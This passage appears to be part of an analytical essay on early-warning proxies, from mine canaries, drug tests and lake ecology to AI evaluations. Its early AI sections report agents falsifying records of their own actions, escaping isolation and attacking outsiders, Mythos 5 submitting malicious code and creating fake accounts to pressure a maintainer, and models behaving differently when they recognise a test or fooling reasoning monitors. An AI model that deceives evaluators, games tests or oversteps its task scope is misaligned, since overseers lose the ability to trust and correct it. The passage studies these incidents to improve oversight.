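The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. About 7% of the records METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small.

The investigation was quick for such a large incident. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long records, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report.

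The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. AISI (2026) describes how Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The incident caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people or organisations.

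Neither incident depended on a product being released to the public. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A toxic vaccine tested on laboratory mice harms only the mice, but an AI system can harm outsiders while people are still testing it.

### Acting before anyone has an explanation

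AISI discovered its incident through a crude proxy. According to its *Incident Report*, the security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving AISI's research systems on 28 July. The team did not need a theory of how AI models work to see that the transfers were worth investigating.

At first, AISI could not say to what extent the agent had believed the situation was a fictional test. But it said in a statement, quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new; that alone warrants attention". AISI strengthened its security and monitoring while still looking for causes, and it no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. After a similar incident at Anthropic, the company examined the training of Mythos 5 but could not fully explain the model's biased reasoning or trace it to a single root cause.

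People can act usefully on an ambiguous warning before they have a theory to explain it. Japanese officials could have closed Minamata Bay without knowing what the poison was, and the alchemists could have given up alchemy without learning about mercury.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all of this, since they recommend roughly that we give up superintelligence. They object to the plan to keep building more capable systems and rely on measurements to show when something is wrong. Cutting off internet access is a good response to a model that cannot get around the restriction, but the OpenAI agents had already got around their isolation from one another. A halt would deal with that problem, but it would mean giving up much more than closing a bay does, and most governments would need much stronger evidence to agree to it.

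People also may not respond to a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the COVID pandemic did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although a laboratory leak was one possible cause. They think people need to prepare their response before the next warning comes, as mine rescuers with a canary did. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

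### A subject that can recognise the test

In October 2026 AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which tested whether other models would behave as Mythos 5 had. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues gave eight models cybersecurity tasks in 100 simulated scenarios and recorded how often they tried to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another newer Anthropic model, in none.

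Some of this large apparent improvement may be real. Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has become less common across its models, and suggests that changes in training are responsible. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to write in their reasoning that their behaviour might be being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the decline came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

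A simple model gives an idea of what recognition would have to explain. Suppose a model attacks at some rate *u* when it does not recognise a test, and never attacks when it does. If it recognises a share *a* of tests, then

observed rate of attacks = *u* × (1 − *a*).

Mythos 5 had an observed attack rate of 60%. If *a*, the share of tests it recognised, was 2%, then *u*, its attack rate in situations it took to be real, was about 61%. If Mythos 5.1 had the same *u*, it would need to recognise about 99.5% of the tests for recognition alone to explain the fall to 0.3%. Less recognition could still easily hide a smaller problem. If Mythos 5.1 recognised 90% of the tests, it would attack in 3% of the situations it took to be real, ten times the observed rate. *a* can't be measured directly, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

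An AI system's behaviour can depend on whether it identifies the situation as a test, so testing can remove the sign that the testers are looking for. This differs from the canary, which falls in bad air whether or not anyone is testing it, and from the contaminated heparin, which passed its test but could not respond to being tested. The change in behaviour need not involve any plan to deceive, since training that rewards good conduct in recognisable tests could also produce it.

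The sensitivity of such a test can also change from one model to the next. Canaries were about as sensitive in 1930 as in 1913, but a test that reliably exposed bad behaviour in last year's models may miss it in this year's if the new models are better at recognising the test.

Recognizing a test can also make the measured attack rate too high. OpenAI's newer models attacked more often, from no runs for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra also stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. A model that treats its surroundings as unreal might do things it would not do otherwise, so 32% could be too high.

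Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model states that it is in a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 wrongly described a real person as simulated. They also cite an OpenAI finding that, in 0.76% of the company's internal use, one of its models showed signs of believing it was in a simulation when the work was real.

Two other proxies performed poorly in the study, the first of which was asking the model. The researchers reconstructed the July incident offline and either let a model continue the task or asked it about the situation. Six of the seven models often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question, and was smaller for some models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was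 real.

The second was the model's written reasoning, which developers check for signs of trouble. Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated the use of AI coding tools as a sign that no real person was involved, although many programmers use them. All the clearly invalid arguments favoured carrying on. A monitor that accepted them would have seen nothing wrong. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

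### Harm that comes after the test

Some dangerous behaviour may not appear until a model is capable enough to carry it out. GPT-5.5 attempted no attacks in 500 runs, but the main reason it gave for holding back was that an attack would be impractical, not that it would be harmful or outside its task. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why OpenAI's later, more capable models attacked more often. If so, GPT-5.5 already had the tendency even though it attempted no attacks. The latency of such a harm depends on progress in AI as well as on time. A short test can still give some warning if the testers record the reasons a model gives for holding back, but only if those are its real reasons.

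Other behaviour may appear only in settings that testers did not include. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training meant to make Mythos 5 behave well may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Their scenarios all involved cybersecurity, so the rates they found are weak evidence about how the same models behave when they give medical advice or manage someone's money. Anthropic also describes the difficulty of building tests that predict real-world behaviour.

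Some harms depend on how many people use a system, and for how long. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. Sycophancy was still a problem in August 2025, months after prominent cases that they link to psychosis and suicide. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000. A trial with 10,000 people would have about a 90% chance of finding no cases, but a product with 100 million users would harm 1,000 of them. If the harm took months of conversation to develop, a week-long trial would miss it however many people took part.

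Psychosis and suicide also happen to people who have never used a chatbot, so a few extra cases do not stand out the way the missing limbs of thalidomide babies did. To detect them, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who do not use the product, or heavy users with light ones. Chatbot conversations can be stored and read later, which would give these researchers an advantage over the doctors who asked mothers which pills they had taken. But such comparisons can begin only after release, when some of the people in them may already have been harmed.

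## What such tests can and cannot detect

The proxies described so far were best at detecting harm that came quickly. Canaries, young coho in tanks and rabbits that developed fevers all revealed hazards within a day. The proxies were worst at detecting harm that took years to appear, or that appeared in someone other than the person exposed.

| Case | What was unknown | What people watched | Lead time | What it missed | How people found the cause |
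|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal mines | Where the gas was, and how much | Canaries and mice | Minutes | Slow poisoning at low concentrations | Chemists already knew the gas |
| Vaccines and other medicines | Any contaminant | Injected mice and guinea pigs | Ample, as testing came before use | Slow poisons and human viruses | For heparin, patients fell ill and chemists analysed the drug |
| Donated blood | The hepatitis C virus | A liver enzyme and an antibody | Ample, as testing came before use | Up to about half of infected donors | Chiron cloned the virus |
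| Minamata | The poison and its source | Cats, by accident | About three years before doctors recognised the disease | Milder poisoning and harm before birth | A neurologist recognised the symptoms, and cats fell ill on factory waste |
| Seattle streams | The chemical | Adult coho | None for the coho | Chemicals that coho tolerate | Chemists divided the mixture and tested each part on fish |
| X-rays | The risk of cancer | Reddened skin | About a decade for skin cancer | Leukaemia and other internal cancers | Researchers followed exposed people for decades |
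| Thalidomide | Harm to embryos | Animals that were not pregnant | None | Missing and shortened limbs | Doctors asked mothers about drugs |
| DES | Cancer in daughters | The mothers' health | None | Cancer about two decades later | Doctors compared patients' mothers with other mothers |
| AI systems | Why they behave as they do | Behaviour in tests | None when the test itself does harm | Behaviour that changes when a model recognises a test | No full explanation yet |

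Tests on medicines and blood gave the most lead time, but they can miss harms that take decades to appear, because a manufacturer cannot hold a vaccine for twenty years to watch for delayed effects in test animals.

The proxy's warning seldom identified the cause. At Minamata and in Seattle, researchers made more progress by testing suspected causes on the same kind of animal in the laboratory, which was practical only because the animals reacted within days or weeks. With thalidomide and DES, doctors traced very rare conditions in patients back to the drugs.

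### Four conditions, and the cases that break them

A proxy is useful if its alarm comes early enough for people to avoid the harm. If the proxy and the people meet the hazard at the same moment, then

time to spare = *C* − *P* − *R*,

where *P* is the time until somebody can see the proxy react, *R* is the time people need to get away, and *C* is the time until they can no longer avoid serious harm. For the rescue party in 0.16% carbon monoxide, whose canary fell after 18 minutes, this gives 37 − 18 − 18, or one minute.

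A proxy works only if it is vulnerable to the same hazard as people. It also has to react visibly and sooner than people do, with enough time between the two reactions for people to escape.

Mice fail the first condition for thalidomide, so even a careful experiment on pregnant mice could have cleared the drug.

People with haemophilia met the first condition for HIV but not the second, because AIDS took years to develop in them, as in other people. No treatment existed then, so *C* was the moment of infection. Measuring lead time to the first symptoms instead can make it look longer than it was.

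AI systems can fail the third condition, because a model that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over. Mine rescuers had a milder version of this problem with mice, whose huddling could hide the effects of gas.

The cancers linked to DES, a drug given to pregnant women, gave a clear warning because eight young women had the same very rare tumour. The warning protected babies whose mothers were not yet pregnant, but it came too late to prevent the exposure of daughters already born, which had happened in the womb.

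A surrogate test measures a marker, such as an enzyme or an antibody, that is not vulnerable to the hazard as a canary is. The test can therefore work only if the marker and the hazard occur together in the people being tested, as anti-HBc and hepatitis C did in American blood donors.

The cats at Minamata met all four conditions for most of the people who later fell ill. The warning failed because *R* was so long. The government did not accept the cause until 1968, about 15 years after the cats began to die. A proxy also needs someone to watch it and to decide in advance what to do if it reacts.

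It is often hard to tell whether an animal meets the conditions. Rabinowitz and Wiley (2008) looked for evidence that animals could warn of airborne chemical weapons, which are known, fast-acting poisons. In many cases they found no good evidence on how animals and people compare in susceptibility, exposure or latency, and they concluded that there was too little evidence to justify using animals routinely.

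### Why every proxy assumes something about the mechanism

People can use a proxy without knowing how a hazard causes harm, but choosing one still requires some assumptions about the hazard. They have to decide what to watch, for how long, and what counts as a reaction, and each decision means that some hazards will go undetected.

The abnormal toxicity test came closest to an exception, because testers would reject a batch if the animals died, whatever the cause. But it could detect a contaminant only if the contaminant harmed rodents within seven days, in a way visible from outside the cage.

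The assumptions can be reasonable even if the theory behind them is wrong, as with the Roman founders and their cattle. They can also be wrong when people know a lot about the hazard, as with Mutscheller's tolerance dose.

Investigating every unusual illness or death, in any species, would remove the need to assume which animal to watch and which symptoms to look for. It would still miss harm that appears too late for anyone to connect it with its cause, and it would produce many false alarms, because animals die for so many reasons.

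### Critical slowing down

Mathematics offers one way to look for warning signs without knowing the mechanism behind a hazard. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) argued that lakes, fish stocks, the climate and the brain show similar symptoms before some abrupt changes, "largely independently of the precise mechanism involved".

A system that can reach a tipping point is like a marble in a bowl. If the sides are steep, a marble that is knocked soon rolls back to the bottom. As conditions worsen, the bowl becomes shallower and the marble takes longer to return, which is called critical slowing down. At the tipping point, one side of the bowl disappears and the marble rolls away to a different resting place. Weather and other disturbances constantly jolt real systems, so nobody has to do it on purpose.

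Scheffer and colleagues use a simple autoregressive model, in which each measurement depends on the one before:

*y*ₙ₊₁ = *a* *y*ₙ + *σ* *ε*ₙ, with *a* = e^(−*r*Δ*t*).

Here *y*ₙ is the system's distance from equilibrium at measurement *n*, *r* is the speed of recovery, and Δ*t* is the time between measurements. The last term is a random shock of typical size *σ*. The variance of *y* is then

variance = *σ*² / (1 − *a*²).

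As recovery slows, *r* falls towards 0 and *a* rises towards 1. Each measurement becomes more like the previous one, which statisticians call rising autocorrelation. The variance also rises, because old shocks have not died away when new ones arrive. If *a* goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, even though the shocks are no larger.

The method seems so general because these equations contain nothing specific to fish, phosphorus or ice. But it assumes that the system stays near an equilibrium, that the shocks keep the same character, and that something is gradually weakening the system's recovery from them.

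Scheffer and colleagues acknowledged that the method would miss several kinds of change. A rare, extreme event can push a system past a threshold even though it still recovers from small disturbances as fast as before. Outside conditions can change quickly and permanently, leaving no gradual approach to detect. Even if the approach is gradual, the record may be too short to show it, or a change in the pattern of shocks may hide it. The signals can also appear before a threshold that does not lead to a catastrophe.

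*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) describes linked systems in which the first to tip gives a warning but the one downstream does not. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) reports that warning signals in systems with several interacting variables may emerge only very close to the tipping point.

The method would miss most of the hazards in the earlier sections for a simpler reason, which is that they don't involve a slow, measurable approach to a threshold. A woman who took thalidomide in the sixth week after her last period, for example, was not gradually nearing a threshold in anything a doctor could have measured.

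#### The trouble with studying past collapses

Much of the early evidence came from historical records. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the abrupt climate changes it examined. The researchers had chosen the eight records because an abrupt change followed, so the result does not establish perfect sensitivity.

Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed that selecting cases because they collapsed can mislead. They simulated an animal population under constant conditions, so it was not approaching a tipping point. They then picked out 266 runs in which the population had collapsed by chance and examined the period just before each collapse. Variance and autocorrelation rose more often in these runs than in the simulations as a whole.

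A population can die out by chance only through a run of bad luck, and several declines in a row look like slow recovery, which is the warning signal. A researcher who studied only the collapses would count the signal as a success. But someone who saw it at the time should have expected the population to recover, because it usually does.

The title refers to a mistake that prosecutors make in court. Even if only a small share of innocent people match a witness's description, a person in a large city who matches it can easily be innocent. Similarly, a signal that often precedes collapses may also occur in many systems that never collapse.

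In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings measured the error rates of such tests. For each of three records, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system nearing a tipping point, then simulated 500 new records from each model. They set the alarm to go off in 5% of the stable records and counted how many of the records nearing a tipping point also triggered it.

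| Original record | Caught by rising variance | Caught by comparing the two models |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated population | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 5.0% | 34% |
| An ice-core record of a glaciation | 5.4% | 100% |

An alarm that goes off in 5% of stable systems and 5% of failing ones doesn't help tell them apart. The second method did much better because it assumed more about the mechanism, looking for one particular kind of approach to a tipping point instead of any increase in variance. The comparison was biased in its favor, though, since the simulated records came from the same models that it was comparing.

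#### Lakes and beehives

Tests on real ecosystems have been mostly disappointing. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) examined the plankton of nine lakes. They classed only four of the 18 records of total plant or animal plankton as showing the kind of transition the theory describes. Even with the data prepared to favor the signals as much as possible, most signals did no better than guessing. A machine-learning model trained to spot tipping points also did poorly.

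A study of honey bees is closer to a fair trial because it includes colonies that survived. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) used temperature records from ten Italian hives. Five were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and collapsed, while beekeepers treated the other five. The researchers scored each signal by how well it separated the two groups, with 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. On the most detailed data, rising variance scored 0.53 and rising autocorrelation 0.38. A fall in average temperature scored 0.66, which could easily be luck with so few hives.

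In the team's simulations, bee colonies did slow down before they collapsed, as the theory predicted. But it took about 1,600 days of data to show this reliably, which is too long for a beekeeper whose colony may die within a year or two.

The best results come from experiments on whole lakes. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports that researchers added large predatory fish to a lake over three years to upset its food web, and used a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. In a later experiment, described by the University of Virginia, researchers fed nutrients into a lake until the signals crossed preset limits. They then stopped, and the algae soon declined. Another lake that kept receiving nutrients had a large bloom. The warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

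These experiments avoid the prosecutor's fallacy because the researchers chose the lakes before anything had happened to them. But the researchers already knew that nutrients cause blooms, which measurements to take, and what to turn off to stop a bloom. Scheffer and colleagues recommended the signals for cases where people have reason to suspect a tipping point. When nobody suspects a hazard, there is no obvious variable to measure.

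### False alarms and missed ones

A warning system with many false alarms can still be worth having. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) argues that people should judge such a system by the benefits of acting on its warnings minus the costs. In the simplest case, it is worth acting on an alarm if

predictive value > cost of responding / loss prevented.

The imaginary proxy in the first section had a predictive value of one in 112. Acting on its alarms is worthwhile if the response does less than a 112th of the harm it prevents when the hazard is real. Mine rescuers easily met this standard, because a false alarm meant only an unnecessary walk. Closing a fishery does much more harm, so it requires better evidence, though not proof that every fish is poisonous.

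Boettiger and Hastings point out that researchers using ordinary statistical tests usually limit the false alarm rate to 5% and accept however many misses result. This treats a false alarm as though it were always worse than an unpredicted catastrophe.

The American swine flu programme of 1976 was a response to a false alarm that may have been reasonable to act on. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how a new strain resembling the virus behind the 1918 pandemic infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey and killed one. President Ford set aside $135 million for vaccine, and about 40 million people received it, but no pandemic followed.

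The influenza pandemic of 1968 had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, the programme was worth its price as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. This calculation leaves out the deaths the programme caused, which are the strongest argument against it. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. That would have avoided the deaths, but officials feared they could not distribute the vaccine in time.

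#### The review of 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of precautionary regulation say it leads governments to restrict many harmless things. Hansen and Tickner examined this claim in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, and counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist.

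Only four of the 88 cases qualified as false alarms: the swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. About a third were real risks, including acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. The remaining cases included alarms that had led to no regulation and measures that reduced one risk while increasing another.

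Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced, but their evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that critics had chosen many of their examples badly. The 88 cases came mostly from a few books and articles by people arguing about overregulation. Because they were not a sample of all alarms, the finding that four of them were false alarms is little evidence of how often alarms are false.

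The definition also leaves out some harmful mistakes. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism frightened British parents, and fewer of them had their children vaccinated. The claim does not count under the definition because no government restricted the vaccine.

The number of false alarms also depends on the standard of proof, because it is very hard to show that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for probable non-carcinogens. If every unsettled case eventually proved harmless, false alarms would make up more than a third of the 88 cases.

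A third of the alleged false alarms were real hazards, and a government that had ignored them would have done harm. This evidence does not support the view that precaution is a blunt instrument that kills new technologies, which Cambridge Network, a British business group, attributes to critics. The number of false alarms matters less than the cost of responding to each one, and some responses, such as labels, are cheap.

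Mobile phones were among the unsettled cases. Most reviews had found that phones were probably safe for people who had used them for less than ten years, but that there was too little evidence about longer use. Ten years of good results can be weak evidence about diseases that take a long time to appear.

### The arithmetic of latency

Suppose 10,000 people take a new drug on the same day, and it will eventually harm 1% of them, or 100 people. The delays vary, with a median of 20 years. Suppose also that they follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the delays form a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two thirds of the cases then appear between 12 and 33 years after the dose. The share of the harm that is visible after *t* years is

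*F*(*t*) = Φ(ln(*t*/20) / 0.5),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

If no cases have appeared, the rule of three still gives an upper limit for the risk, but it has to allow for the harm that has not had time to show:

upper limit for eventual harm = 3 / (*n* × *F*(*t*)).

| Years since the dose | Share of harm visible | Expected cases | Eventual harm still possible if there are no cases |
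|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.3 | 11% |
| 10 | 8% | 8 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 50% | 50 | 0.06% |

After five years, there is about a 76% chance that nobody has fallen ill. Finding no cases by then would also be compatible with a drug that eventually harms about 11% of the people who took it, or nearly 1,100 people. Dividing 3 by 10,000 without accounting for latency gives an upper limit of 0.03%, which is too low by a factor of about 360.

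Five more years make a large difference. If there are still no cases after ten years, the eventual risk of harm is probably below 0.4% and very unlikely to be as high as 1%.

These limits depend on the spread of the delays as well as their median. If the standard deviation of the logarithms were 0.25 instead of 0.5, almost no cases would appear within five years, and even a very dangerous drug would look safe. If it were 1, about eight cases would appear. Researchers can estimate the spread for a known disease from earlier patients, but they have to guess it for a hazard that nobody has identified, so they cannot calculate a reliable limit from five years without cases.

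As with thalidomide and DES, the disease also has to be rare enough for the eight cases to stand out. If 1 person in 1,000 normally develops it each year, doctors would expect about 100 cases in ten years among 10,000 people, and nobody would notice eight more.

#### Why rapid growth makes it worse

Real products gain users over time. Suppose 10,000 people start taking the drug each year, and investigators become suspicious once there have been ten cases. The tenth case appears in the ninth year, when 90,000 people have taken the drug and 900 of them will eventually become ill.

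If the number of new users doubles every year, there are more cases in total, so investigators become suspicious a year earlier, in the eighth year. But by then about 2.5 million people have taken the drug, and about 25,500 of them will eventually be ill, 28 times as many as without this growth.

Most of the users in the second example are also recent. Half started in the eighth year, so almost none of the harm to them could have appeared yet. Anyone who divided the number of cases by the number of users would get a reassuringly tiny risk. *In conclusion*, the last chapter of the European Environment Agency's report, describes a world that now adopts technology faster and makes policy more slowly. In the example, each year of delay roughly doubles the number of people harmed.

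### Partial remedies for latency

The quickest remedy is to measure exposure instead of waiting for illness, as Evans did with radium. This works only if people know what to measure and how much of it is dangerous, and if somebody acts on the result. Nobody acted on the mercury found in the Minamata fishermen's hair.

Stored samples help when nobody yet knows what to measure, as umbilical cords did at Minamata and old blood samples did for hepatitis C. Keeping samples does not prevent any harm at first, but it can save years once somebody suspects a particular cause. It would be sensible to do this for many new products.

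Long follow-up requires fewer assumptions, since researchers can record any disease that occurs, but it is slow. Following all 10,000 people in the example for 20 years would reveal about 50 cases, which would make the danger obvious if the disease were rare. By then, doctors could help the other 50 people only if early treatment were possible. The findings would mainly help people who had not yet taken the drug. Follow-up also has to continue through years when it seems to be finding nothing, as the examinations of atomic bomb survivors seemed to be in 1954.

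Disease registries, which record every case of a disease in a region, are a cheaper way to detect rare harms. A study of 10,000 users may contain no cases at all, while a registry covering millions of people can collect dozens. Investigators can then look for what the patients have in common, as Herbst and his colleagues did with only eight. This method works badly for common diseases. It also requires knowing what patients were exposed to decades earlier, so a registry is much more useful alongside good records of prescriptions, jobs or other exposures.

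These three remedies lead to earlier discovery but do not limit how many people are exposed in the meantime. Gradual introduction limits that number. If regulators had held the drug in the example to its first 10,000 users for ten years, it would have harmed 100 people, and about eight cases would have appeared. People who had not yet received the drug would also have been a comparison group.

Such a test makes everyone else wait ten years for a drug that may be good for them. That might be acceptable for a sleeping pill with several rivals, but delaying the first effective treatment for a deadly disease would probably kill more people than the hidden hazard. Even ten years without a case would not rule out the drug eventually harming 0.4% of the people who take it, or 4,000 in every million.

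Slower growth is a more realistic aim than a ten-year halt. If the number of new users had doubled every two years instead of every year, far fewer people would have taken the drug by the eighth year. Slower growth is most attractive for products whose benefits can wait and whose effects nobody can undo. It is also the only one of the four remedies that protects people from a hazard before anyone thinks to look for it.
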